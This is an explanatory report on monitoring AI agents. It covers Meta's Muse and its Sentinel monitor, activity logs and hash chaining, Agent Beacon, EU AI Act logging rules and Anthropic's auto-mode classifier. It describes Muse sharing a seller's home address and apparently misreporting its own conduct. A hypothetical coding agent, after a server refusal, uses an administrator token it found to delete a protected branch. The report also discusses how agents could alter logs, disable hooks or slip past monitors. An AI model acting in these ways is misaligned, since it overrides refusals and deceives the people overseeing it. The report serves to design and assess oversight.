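# Light continuous monitoring of what AI systems do, and whether it can be both accepted and effective

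## What continuous monitoring of AI actions is and what makes it light

Continuous monitoring of AI actions means that software, sometimes with people's help, tracks what an AI system does for as long as the system runs. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies now offer agents that answer email, buy things, write code and negotiate prices, and no person reads most of what those agents do. Monitoring is light when it rarely interrupts the people around it, collects little information about them and hardly slows the work. Whether light monitoring also catches the violations that matter is a separate, harder question.

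An AI agent's user may see little of what it does. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer Robb didn't know turned up outside his home at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a deal, given the man Robb's address for the pickup and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when he arrived. The Associated Press reported the incident in October, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

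NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer had said he would come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply saying that Robb was there. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb heard about all this from Muse afterwards.

Early reports, including TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, said that Muse had acted without permission. But according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Robb later explained that Muse had written a reply template containing the pickup address, and that he had ticked "allow always" rather than "allow one time", believing the agent would still check with him before giving anyone the address. Muse sent the template to everyone who made an offer.

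### What a monitor could have seen, and when

Software monitoring this sale could have stepped in at several points. The first was when Muse put a home address into a template and Robb gave standing permission to send it. The software could also have stepped in whenever a message containing the address was about to go to a stranger, and again when Muse accepted an offer and agreed to a pickup that evening without knowing whether Robb would be home. By 9:15 the address had long since been sent, and a monitor could at best have alerted Robb or held back the false reply twelve minutes later. Someone reading the exchange the next morning would have found all these steps too late to undo any of them.

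Muse did have a monitor. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same cloud machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user to decide, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that Sentinel compares Muse's actions, and the information Muse sends out, with the permissions the user has granted. Press accounts do not make clear how Sentinel handled Robb's messages, but a monitor applying that standard would probably not have stopped them, because Robb had given the permission.

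The same experiment produced a second, simpler error. For another item, Muse seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake. Because Robb's rule was a number, comparing the suggested price with his minimum before the message was sent would have been enough to catch the error.

The *user* is the person who gives the agent instructions, in this case Robb. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs an AI system and serves it to users, here Meta. An *action*, which engineers often call a tool call, is one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as running a command, changing a file or, for Muse, sending the buyer a message. A *session* is the full sequence of instructions, reasoning, actions and results in one run of an agent. Robb's request, the template, the haggling and the apology Muse sent the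 buyer could all belong to one session. A *monitor* is software, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's behaviour and flags suspected violations.

A monitor has to be separate from the agent it watches because the agent may misreport what it did, as a second dispute over Muse suggests. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, asked Muse how it had obtained the content of his private messages, and Muse answered that it was syncing his device's notifications. Meta's David Singleton said this was inaccurate, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Aten and Meta still disagree about what happened on his computer. But if Singleton is right, Muse gave its user a false account of its conduct, and a user with no other record could not have known. Meta's engineers seem to have considered a similar risk. Sheasha (2026)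 writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that they assumed the agent might be under attack, so they route every outside interaction through a Sentinel that the agent cannot override.

### Four forms of oversight

Oversight of an agent takes four main forms, and they differ in how much of the user's attention they need.

The heaviest form of monitoring is to have a person approve each action. The agent stops, shows what it is about to do and waits. Muse does this for every purchase. A person who understands the action can stop it before it does harm, and can apply knowledge that no software has, such as whether he will be home at nine. But the person may not really be deciding. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems that include a human as a formality, with a design that leaves no room for that person's judgment. Meta's executives told Axios that too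 many requests lead people to approve by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue.

A real-time software monitor checks each action before it takes effect. Most of the time the user notices nothing, because they are notified only when the monitor blocks an action or escalates the decision. The drawback is that the monitor must decide immediately, using only the information available at that moment.

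In after-the-fact review, a monitor or a person reads the whole session once it has ended, so the user does not have to do anything while the agent works. The reviewer can see when steps that look harmless one at a time (a template, a standing permission, a polite answer to an offer) add up to a disclosure. The review cannot recall a message already sent, but it can stop the next one and lead the deployer to change a rule.

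The lightest form of continuous monitoring is a log that nobody reads until something goes wrong. Muse keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do, and every permission the user has approved. Such a record could settle a dispute over whether Robb had agreed to share his address, but only if someone notices the incident and can understand the entries. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs works only when the procedure can identify what happened. They add that a second review can correct a reviewer's slip, but more reviews do not help when the reviewers don't understand enough to recognise the failure.

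Manheim and Homewood also divide this list in two. They use *control* for operational measures that act before or during an action, and *oversight* for governance and for review after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects and repairs them, and prevents them only by triggering some control. For example, reviewing a log prevents later failures only if someone then changes what the agent may do.

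### The three measures of Chan and colleagues

Researchers had set out most of these options before agents were common. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. It proposes three measures to give regulators, companies and the public this information.

The first measure is the *agent identifier*, a mark showing other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction. An identifier on messages like those Muse sent from Robb's account would show the buyer that software had agreed to the pickup. The most limited version shows only that some agent took part. A fuller version identifies the particular agent and includes what the paper calls an agent card, which may list the goals the user has set, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.

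*Real-time monitoring* is automated analysis of an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer can flag or block a problem. Chan and colleagues think it suits breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive information or exceeding a usage cap. It can also catch large actions that break no rule. For example, they suggest that a deployer might pause a transaction above a certain amount until it has verified that the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. More ambitious versions combine information from many agents to detect problems such as price collusion, which would not be visible in the conduct of any one agent.

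*Activity logs* are stored records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs. They range from brief summaries or samples to a full account of everything the agent did. Chan's own summary, also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, argues that they are worth keeping because people may recognise some behaviour as harmful only long after it occurred, when a real-time check has already let it pass.

Chan and colleagues say that each of the three measures can be more or less intrusive and informative. Fuller versions reveal more, but they also intrude more on privacy, cost more money and take more expertise to interpret. The paper concludes that the amount of information collected should rise with the risk of the activity. An agent that trades on financial markets might be monitored at least as strictly as a human trader, while an agent that plans a holiday would not face such strict monitoring.

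This argument rests on design and analogy. The paper contains no experiment, and its authors present a range of options without urging anyone to adopt them at once. The argument also relies on the deployer, who can see an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the agent. The paper treats intrusiveness more or less as a single scale, but one of its own examples suggests otherwise. The authors stress that real-time monitoring does not require storing a log, since a messaging service can delete a harmful message as soon as a filter catches it and keep no copy of the conversation. Such a filter is hard to place on a single scale because it reads every message but stores none of them.

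### Kinds of intrusiveness

The burden of monitoring can be split into four parts. The first is interruption, the number of times monitoring stops a person to ask something. The second is delay and cost, meaning the time each check adds and the computing someone has to pay for. The third is the data collected, with what the monitor reads counted separately from what it stores. The fourth is who can see the data, whether the user alone, the user's employer, the deployer's staff or a regulator.

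A method can be light in one respect and heavy in another. Approval prompts interrupt constantly but need no stored data. A complete log never interrupts anyone and adds almost no delay, but it may contain a person's whole correspondence. Real-time checks rarely interrupt and don't require storage, but they add overhead to every action. The order of the four forms of oversight above therefore mainly reflects how much of the user's attention they take. Someone who worries mainly about privacy might reverse that order.

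Who can see the data depends partly on where the monitor runs. Meta has announced a version of Muse, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts the user's cloud machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta cannot look inside. If Sentinel still runs on that machine, it could read every action without exposing them to outsiders. This would presumably also stop Meta from reviewing sessions itself, or from learning from them unless users chose to share them. Limiting access makes monitoring easier to accept, but it also leaves the people who might improve it with less evidence.

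Some of the burden of monitoring falls on people who never chose to use an agent. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. A log of that agent's inputs would store those messages too.

### How to measure acceptance and effectiveness

People accept a monitoring method if they leave it on, do not route around it and consent to the data it collects. The first two are behaviours, so a deployer can count how many users keep the checks, how many choose standing permissions and how many move their work to an unmonitored tool. Robb did two things that belong in such a count. He clicked "allow always", which removed the approval step he later wished he had, and he then disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

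Consent is harder to measure. Robb had agreed to the permission but misunderstood it. Default settings add to the difficulty. According to Meta's UK notice, the setting that lets the company use people's interactions to improve its AI is on by default, so a user who never opens that menu is indistinguishable from one who considered the setting and agreed to it. A high share of users leaving such a setting on is therefore weak evidence of consent unless they also knew what they had left on.

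Four quantities determine how effective a monitor is, and three of them are simple ratios. As an invented example, suppose a monitor reads 1,010 actions, 10 of which are real violations.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless action | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 28 | 982 | 1,010 |

*Recall* is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real violations, here only 8 of 28, or about 29%, despite the 2% false-positive rate. Precision largely determines whether people keep reading the flags.

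*Coverage* is the share of all activity that the monitor sees. If the agent took another 1,010 actions that the monitor did not see, including 10 more violations, coverage would be 50%. The monitor would have caught 8 of 20 violations, so its recall would be 40% across all actions, compared with 80% on the actions it saw.

*Time to detection* is the interval between a violation and when a person or system flags it. Its importance depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. An offer below the seller's minimum can often be withdrawn within minutes, but a disclosed home address can't be taken back, so only a check before the message is sent is fast enough for that kind of disclosure.

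All four figures depend on what counts as a violation. The permissions on file allowed the message with Robb's address, so by that standard a monitor that let it through made no error. But if a violation is anything outside what Robb thought he had agreed to, the same monitor missed the one event that mattered that day. Meta describes Sentinel as covering everything that leaves the machine, so better coverage would not have changed the outcome, though a different definition of a violation might have.

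## Activity logs and how much detail they keep

Robb could piece together his keyboard sale because the messages were sent from his own account, where he could take screenshots of them. Much of what agents do leaves no such record. If an agent deletes a file or calls another company's software, the agent's own report may be the only evidence of what happened, unless another program logged the event at the time. How much people can later learn from an activity log depends on how much detail it keeps about each event.

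Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up the old branches" in a shared software project. A branch is a separate line of work on the code, which a programmer later merges into the main version. The agent lists the branches and deletes twelve that the team has already merged. It then tries to delete payments-retry, which holds a colleague's unfinished work, but the server blocks the deletion because the team has protected that branch. The agent opens a configuration file, finds an administrator's access token and uses it to delete the branch. Nobody had asked it to delete unfinished work or given it the token.

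### What goes into a log entry

To take an action such as deleting a branch, a language model writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool and returns the result. Logging usually happens in the harness because the agent's tool calls go through it. Some harnesses write the records themselves. In others, an engineer installs a hook, a small script that the harness runs whenever a certain event occurs. The usual triggers are the start of a session, a new prompt, a tool call, a file edit, and a person's decision to approve or reject something. It is safer to log each action both before and after it runs, because an action that crashes the machine might otherwise leave no trace.

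The logger then fills in the fields. A full entry for the last deletion might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 |
| Agent identifier | The particular copy of the coding agent |
| User | The developer's account |
| Session and parent step | The clean-up session, and the step that led to this one |
| Tool | Run command |
| Arguments | Delete payments-retry, using the administrator's token |
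| Result | Branch deleted |
| Reasoning | "No changes for 60 days, so this counts as old" |

Real entries often hold less detail. AAIF's *Agent observability* prints a sample record of an agent searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The record includes identifiers for the whole job, the step and the parent step, along with the duration (1,247 milliseconds), the amount of text the model read and wrote, and an estimated cost of about a fifth of a cent. It only summarizes the result, as "10 issues returned, 3 open". The arguments are replaced by a notice that software on the user's side removed them before sending the record. A reader could tell that the agent searched and roughly what came back, but not what it searched for.

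The sample follows the style of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. A common format lets a company that uses agents from several makers search all their logs together. The standard's conventions for generative AI were still experimental in mid-2026, so the field names may change.

The simplest place to store the entries is a file on the machine where the agent runs. Many organisations also send them to a central system. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, keeps recent agent records in a database for quick searching and holds compressed copies in cheaper storage until the retention period ends.

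### Keeping the agent from altering the log

An agent that can run any command its user could run can probably edit or delete a log file on its own machine. The basic remedy is for the harness to send each entry at once to another machine, through an account that can add entries but cannot change or remove them. The agent should have no password or token for that machine, which can be hard to guarantee because agents can find tokens in configuration files.

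Engineers can also make tampering visible where they cannot prevent it. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. The logger computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the code before it:

*code of entry n = hash(text of entry n, code of entry n − 1)*

If someone later edits entry 9 to remove the mention of the token, its text no longer matches its stored code. Replacing that code only moves the mismatch to entry 10, whose code was computed from the old one. An agent with full control of the file could still recompute every code from entry 9 onwards, or cut off the end of the log. The logger therefore has to send the latest code at regular intervals to a place the agent can't reach, so that an auditor can check the log against it. The code is short and reveals almost nothing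 about the entries, so an outside party could hold it without seeing any of the developer's data.

This technique, called hash chaining, makes a log tamper-evident, which means it shows whether anyone changed the entries after the logger wrote them, but not whether they were true or complete to begin with. If the harness records the agent's own description of what a command did, and that description is false, the chain will show only that nobody has changed it since. If the agent manages to switch off the hook, the chain will contain nothing about what the agent does next.

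### One session at four levels of detail

The clean-up session took sixteen actions: one listing, twelve harmless deletions, the refused attempt, the opening of the configuration file and the final deletion. The log's level of detail determines how much of this a reviewer could see.

| Level | What the log shows | Violations a reviewer could find | What it reveals about the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
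| Usage metadata only | A burst of requests from one account, with times, amounts of text and cost | Breaches of a usage cap, or use at strange hours; neither of the two violations here | Working hours and reliance on the agent |
| Action names | The kind of each action and whether it succeeded | Use of a forbidden tool; perhaps a suspicious retry after a refusal | The kind of work done |
| Actions with arguments | The names of the deleted branches, the path of the configuration file, the commands | The lost branch and probably the borrowed token | Project and file names, names of colleagues, possibly passwords |
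| Full session | Also the request, the agent's written reasoning and everything the tools returned | Both violations, and whether the developer had authorised either | Everything the developer typed and the agent read, including source code |

The second level is only as informative as the names of the tools. An agent with separate tools called "send email" and "make payment" leaves a useful list. But coding agents do much of their work through one general tool for running commands, so the log of this session might be "run command" repeated sixteen times.

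A command's arguments show what the agent did, but often not whether it was allowed to do it. If the developer had written "and delete payments-retry, we've dropped it", the agent would have been following an instruction when it ran the same command, although taking the administrator's token would still have been a violation. The log has to include the request for a reader to tell the two cases apart. Who reads the log also matters, because a security analyst who doesn't know the project would see thirteen deleted branches, with nothing to mark payments-retry as the important one.

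Arguments can also contain secrets. The final command may include an administrator's token, which everyone with access to the log would then have. This is a reason, besides the developer's privacy, to remove such strings before the record leaves the machine.

A deployer can log some actions in more detail than others. Chan and colleagues point out that a log may record only actions above a certain significance. Here the harness could keep the full command for every deletion and every access to a file that holds credentials, and only the name of any other action. Such a log would probably have exposed both violations without storing the developer's request or any source code. But somebody must decide beforehand which actions are significant, and the log will tend to keep the least detail about kinds of violation that nobody expected.

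Grafana Labs offers three such settings for coding agents: metadata only, everything except the content of tool calls, and full capture. The default is metadata only, so prompts, tool calls and their results stay on the developer's machine unless someone chooses to send them. Under that default, the company's central record would not show what happened to payments-retry.

### Misuse indicators from billing data

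A great advantage of usage metadata is that providers already collect it for billing. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) bases a proposal on this. The paper was written before agents were common, and it covers companies that rent out ready-made models for tasks such as recognising faces or translating text. A customer sends an image for the provider's model to analyse, and the provider often doesn't know how the customer will use the results. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for these services by use, so each had some record of its customers' requests.

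The proposal is to look in such records for *misuse indicators*, patterns of use that deserve a closer look. Javadi and colleagues give five examples for image services:

- A customer sends face-detection requests at a very high rate, which might mean surveillance of a whole population.
- The images contain very many faces, as pictures of crowds do.
- The customer analyses a large number of different faces over time.
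- The customer searches for the same face again and again, which might mean that it is tracking one person.
- The service keeps detecting objects on a watch list, such as placards, which might mean that someone is screening protests.

The proposal starts from metadata that providers already hold, but most of its examples need more data. Only the request rate comes straight from the metadata. The provider must look at what the model returned to count faces, and may have to keep records of inputs and outputs to notice repeated searches for one person.

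Providers can also compare usage patterns in metadata to look for misuse without knowing in advance what form it takes. A provider could flag a customer whose use suddenly changes, such as one that starts combining face detection with a service it never used before, or one whose pattern differs from everyone else's, on the assumption that most customers behave properly. Security teams already use this kind of anomaly detection to find intruders in computer networks.

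Javadi and colleagues proposed the concept but did not test it, so there are no figures for how many misusers such indicators would catch or how many innocent customers they would flag. They stress that an indicator is only a reason to investigate. For agents, the approach seems best suited to high-volume harm, such as an agent sending thousands of messages or starting hundreds of copies of itself. It would miss the deletion of payments-retry, because one command among sixteen doesn't change the usage pattern.

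The law may also discourage providers from monitoring. Some metadata, such as a customer's IP address, can count as personal data under European law, though aggregated usage figures probably don't. Under the EU liability rules of the time, a hosting service was not liable for illegal content it did not know about. It was unclear whether this protection covered providers of AI services, but Javadi and colleagues suspected that some might prefer to "play dumb" rather than discover something they would have to act on.

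### Agent Beacon and its settings

Companies that want more than metadata can now install tools made for agents. One is Agent Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs (Help Net Security, *Agent Beacon*, June 2026). It collects records from coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, running on a developer's laptop, in the cloud or in the automated systems that build and test software. Beacon sets up Claude Code and Codex CLI to send OpenTelemetry records to a collector on the same machine. For Cursor, it installs hooks that capture prompts, commands, approvals and file edits where Cursor makes them available. The collector converts everything into one format and writes it to a local log. A company can then forward the records to the central system its security team searches for signs of attack.

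Beacon records everything by default, the opposite of Grafana's default. A company can set it to leave out prompt text, command output, exact code changes or raw event attributes. In a redacted mode, it removes sensitive material from chosen content fields on the local machine, trims long entries and keeps the rest. A third mode keeps the chosen content, up to a size limit, in logs that stay on the machine or under the customer's control.

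If the log of the clean-up session left out the prompt text, a reviewer couldn't see what the developer had asked for. Leaving out command output would probably remove the server's refusal, which is the point where the agent should have stopped. Leaving out code changes would lose nothing, since the agent never edited any code. Code changes would matter more for an agent that writes software all day, so a company with both kinds of work might reasonably want two settings.

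Even at full capture, Beacon does not monitor operating system processes or collect command-line history, and it has no general way to attribute credential use. Its log could contain the command that deleted payments-retry without showing whose token the agent used. If the agent had written a script and run it, the log might show the script starting but not each thing the script did.

Justin D'Souza, Asymptote's chief executive, told Help Net Security that the older security software companies use to detect attacks on their computers misses what an agent is trying to do and how its actions relate to the user's task. His company sells a remedy, but his point seems fair. A program that watches processes would record an agent's deletion command under the developer's account, much as if the developer had typed it. D'Souza also concedes that the industry still has no standard way to write rules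 for detecting suspicious agent behaviour that different tools could share, which he blames on the lack of a common format for the records.

Few organisations seem to watch their agents this closely yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, McRee (2026) wrote in *numbat* that tools for observing agents in real time were not yet standard practice, even at the laboratories that build the agents. This is one security specialist's judgment, unsupported by a survey, in an article introducing another open-source monitoring tool.

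### Linking logs over time and between agents

Some harms don't show up in the log of any single session, however detailed it is. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent with the standing goal of hiring people who will do well at a company. It screens applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later analyses how the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, each rejection may look ordinary, and the bias may show only when someone compares several years of decisions, or the decisions of many companies that use similar agents.

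To find such a pattern, investigators need logs that outlast the agent. Chan and colleagues argue that if the company has since replaced the agent with a new one that has the same instructions and memory, investigators may have to combine the two logs and treat the second agent as a continuation of the first. They suggest recording how long an agent has been running, whether it writes to an external memory and how much computing it has used, since these details show how persistent it is.

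A company has to choose how long to keep its logs before it knows which harms will appear. Grafana Labs warns that a longer retention period applies only from the time of the change, so it doesn't restore data already deleted under the old setting.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its task, create a different gap in the logs. Suppose the coding agent had handed the last deletion to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's log would contain an instruction to delete payments-retry and the command that deleted it, so the deletion would look proper. The first agent's log would contain the developer's vague request but no deletion. A reader would need both logs to see that the instruction to delete unfinished work came from the first agent, not the developer.

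A harness that starts a sub-agent can easily link it to its parent by writing the parent step's identifier into each of the sub-agent's log entries. Making this link is much harder when an agent calls a copy of itself through an ordinary online service, as any customer might. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining that an agent had created a sub-agent.

Groups of agents that belong to different people raise the same problem on a larger scale. With combined logs, researchers could trace how a malfunction in one agent spreads to others, or notice that agents are communicating in ways they shouldn't. Even one company's agents may leave scattered records. D'Souza's *Agent Visibility Beyond the Endpoint* describes agents that run in code editors, terminals, build systems and hosted services, which leaves security teams with fragments of what happened, some in formats that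 only the vendor's product can read.

An agent identifier can connect such fragments if it is sent with the agent's requests. In the clean-up session, the service that hosts the code keeps its own log. Without an identifier, that log shows only a deletion made with the administrator's token, so the administrator appears to be responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the identifier as a header, a line of information sent with a request, like the one that tells a website which browser is visiting. The hosting service would store this line with the deletion, and the deployer could use it to find the session and the developer's original request. The agent card linked to the identifier may also record whether a user or another agent started the agent, so an investigator could trace a chain of sub-agents back to a person.

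The deployer's log is better for understanding why the agent acted, while the hosting service's log is better for establishing what happened to the branch. The hosting service's log also provides an independent check on the deployer's, since the agent would have to tamper with two companies' systems to hide the deletion.

If anyone can type an identifier into a header, anyone can also copy it or leave it out. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where an agent comes from. They also note that people who run agents on their own hardware bypass the deployer, so there may be no deployer's log to connect. Identifiers that link an agent's activities across many services also link its user's activities, which makes linked logs a greater privacy risk than separate ones.

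### The duty to log under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require some logging for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or because it performs a safety function in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. An agent that selects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies a software project normally would not.

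Under the Act, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For a hiring agent, the deployer would be the employer and the provider would be the software company.

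Four articles matter most for logs:

- **Automatic recording.** Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.
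- **Retention by the provider.** Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, obliges providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different rule.
- **Monitoring and retention by the deployer.** The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same six-month minimum on deployers for the logs under their control. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.
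- **Monitoring after sale.** Under Article 72, in the copy that Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) provides, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of the data.

Articles 12 and 19 cover making and keeping a record, but a provider could satisfy both with a log that nobody opens, because the requirement to look comes from Articles 26 and 72.

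None of this binds most companies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the requirements in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The new dates do not cover the duty to monitor after sale in Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so that duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates either.

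A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A company that puts a hiring agent on the market in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore avoid the logging duties indefinitely, but probably not if it keeps improving the agent.

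### What the law leaves open about detail

Article 12 lists required fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the Act states what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, concludes that companies must work out which data to record from their own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

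Of the four levels of detail in the clean-up session, usage metadata alone would hardly meet the purposes of Article 12, because times and costs seldom show that a system has become dangerous. It is unclear from the text whether action names would be enough, or whether a hiring agent's log must include its reasons for rejecting someone. A provider could cite data-protection law to justify storing little, or Article 12 to justify storing everything. The articles on logging also don't require the log to be tamper-evident or an agent's records to be linked to those of its sub-agents.

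The six-month minimum is short for the harm that Chan and colleagues had in mind. If a hiring bias takes three years to notice, a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted those from when the bias began. The Act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a regulator could argue that recruitment needs longer, but until someone tests that argument, companies will have to judge for themselves. Companies also only have to keep logs that are "under their control", so an employer may have none to keep if the hiring agent runs on the software company's servers.

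The EU will issue more guidance, but with less legal force than it first planned. The original text, still visible in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, called for a binding template, due in February 2026, for the plan that providers must write for monitoring after sale. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

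The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing AI, order companies it supervises to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to judge their compliance. This power may matter more for agents. The Office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as agents that AI companies build on their own models and sell. Such an order could stop a company from deleting logs once the six months are up, but it could not recover a command's arguments if the company had logged only the command's name.

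## Automated checks on each action before it runs

People could use an activity log to find which command deleted the payments-retry branch, but preventing the deletion would have required a real-time monitor. Such a monitor has to be quick and raise few false alarms, or people will turn it off.

Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026 for its coding agent Claude Code, is an unusually well-documented example. In its manual setting, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files, and users accept nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how, in auto mode, a second language model, called a classifier, decides instead whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*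 (2026).

The classifier mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Examples in Anthropic's internal incident log include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The agent that borrowed an administrator's token to delete payments-retry behaved similarly.

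### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first holds tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions the user has already allowed by a rule. The second holds edits to files inside the project. Actions in both tiers run without a check. Anthropic reasons that checking edits would slow routine work, and that programmers can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The third tier holds everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. These actions go to the classifier.

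Rules that users wrote earlier could have undermined this arrangement. For example, many people had told Claude Code always to allow any command that starts Python, and a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a program that formats code. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete. The automatic approval of edits also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, lists protected locations where it does not apply.

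### How the classifier decides

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again and writes out its reasoning before it decides. Only this second decision can block the action. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

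The instructions tell the model to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. For instance, if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model should assess the script's contents. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, sending internal data outside, switching off logs and searching for usable passwords. The model then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Users can change the rules and name the services they trust.

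Authorisation is meant to be narrow, so under Anthropic's instructions a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. A classifier that followed this strictly would have stopped the deletion of payments-retry, but it might also have stopped some of the twelve harmless deletions that came first. The developer would have seen those blocks as false alarms.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to allow something it should block. In the clean-up session, the agent had reasoned that a branch without changes for 60 days counts as old, which sounds sensible but has nothing to do with whether it had permission. Anthropic also removes the tools' results, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted to take control of the agent.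 A separate filter scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest violations when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

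The chosen design gives the classifier too little context. It could not have seen the server reject the request to delete payments-retry, or the listing that showed which branches the team had merged. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

Sub-agents need extra checks because an order to delete unfinished work, like the one in the logs, can look legitimate given only the information the sub-agent has. Auto mode runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's actual request is still available to check against. It runs the classifier again when the sub-agent returns its results, but can then only attach a warning.

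### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to make one extra attempt, without interrupting the user. The check also requires little new data about the user, because the model that runs the agent has already processed the messages and commands the check reads.

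### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second consisted of real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third consisted of artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Number of actions | Type of error | After stage one | After both stages |
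|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Violations missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Violations missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system tolerable to use. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, close to the limit at which the agent stops. Both stages together would wrongly block about one. But the second stage also releases some violations that the first had caught, which is why the miss rates rise. (Even at 0.4%, most blocks could be mistaken if violations are rare enough.)

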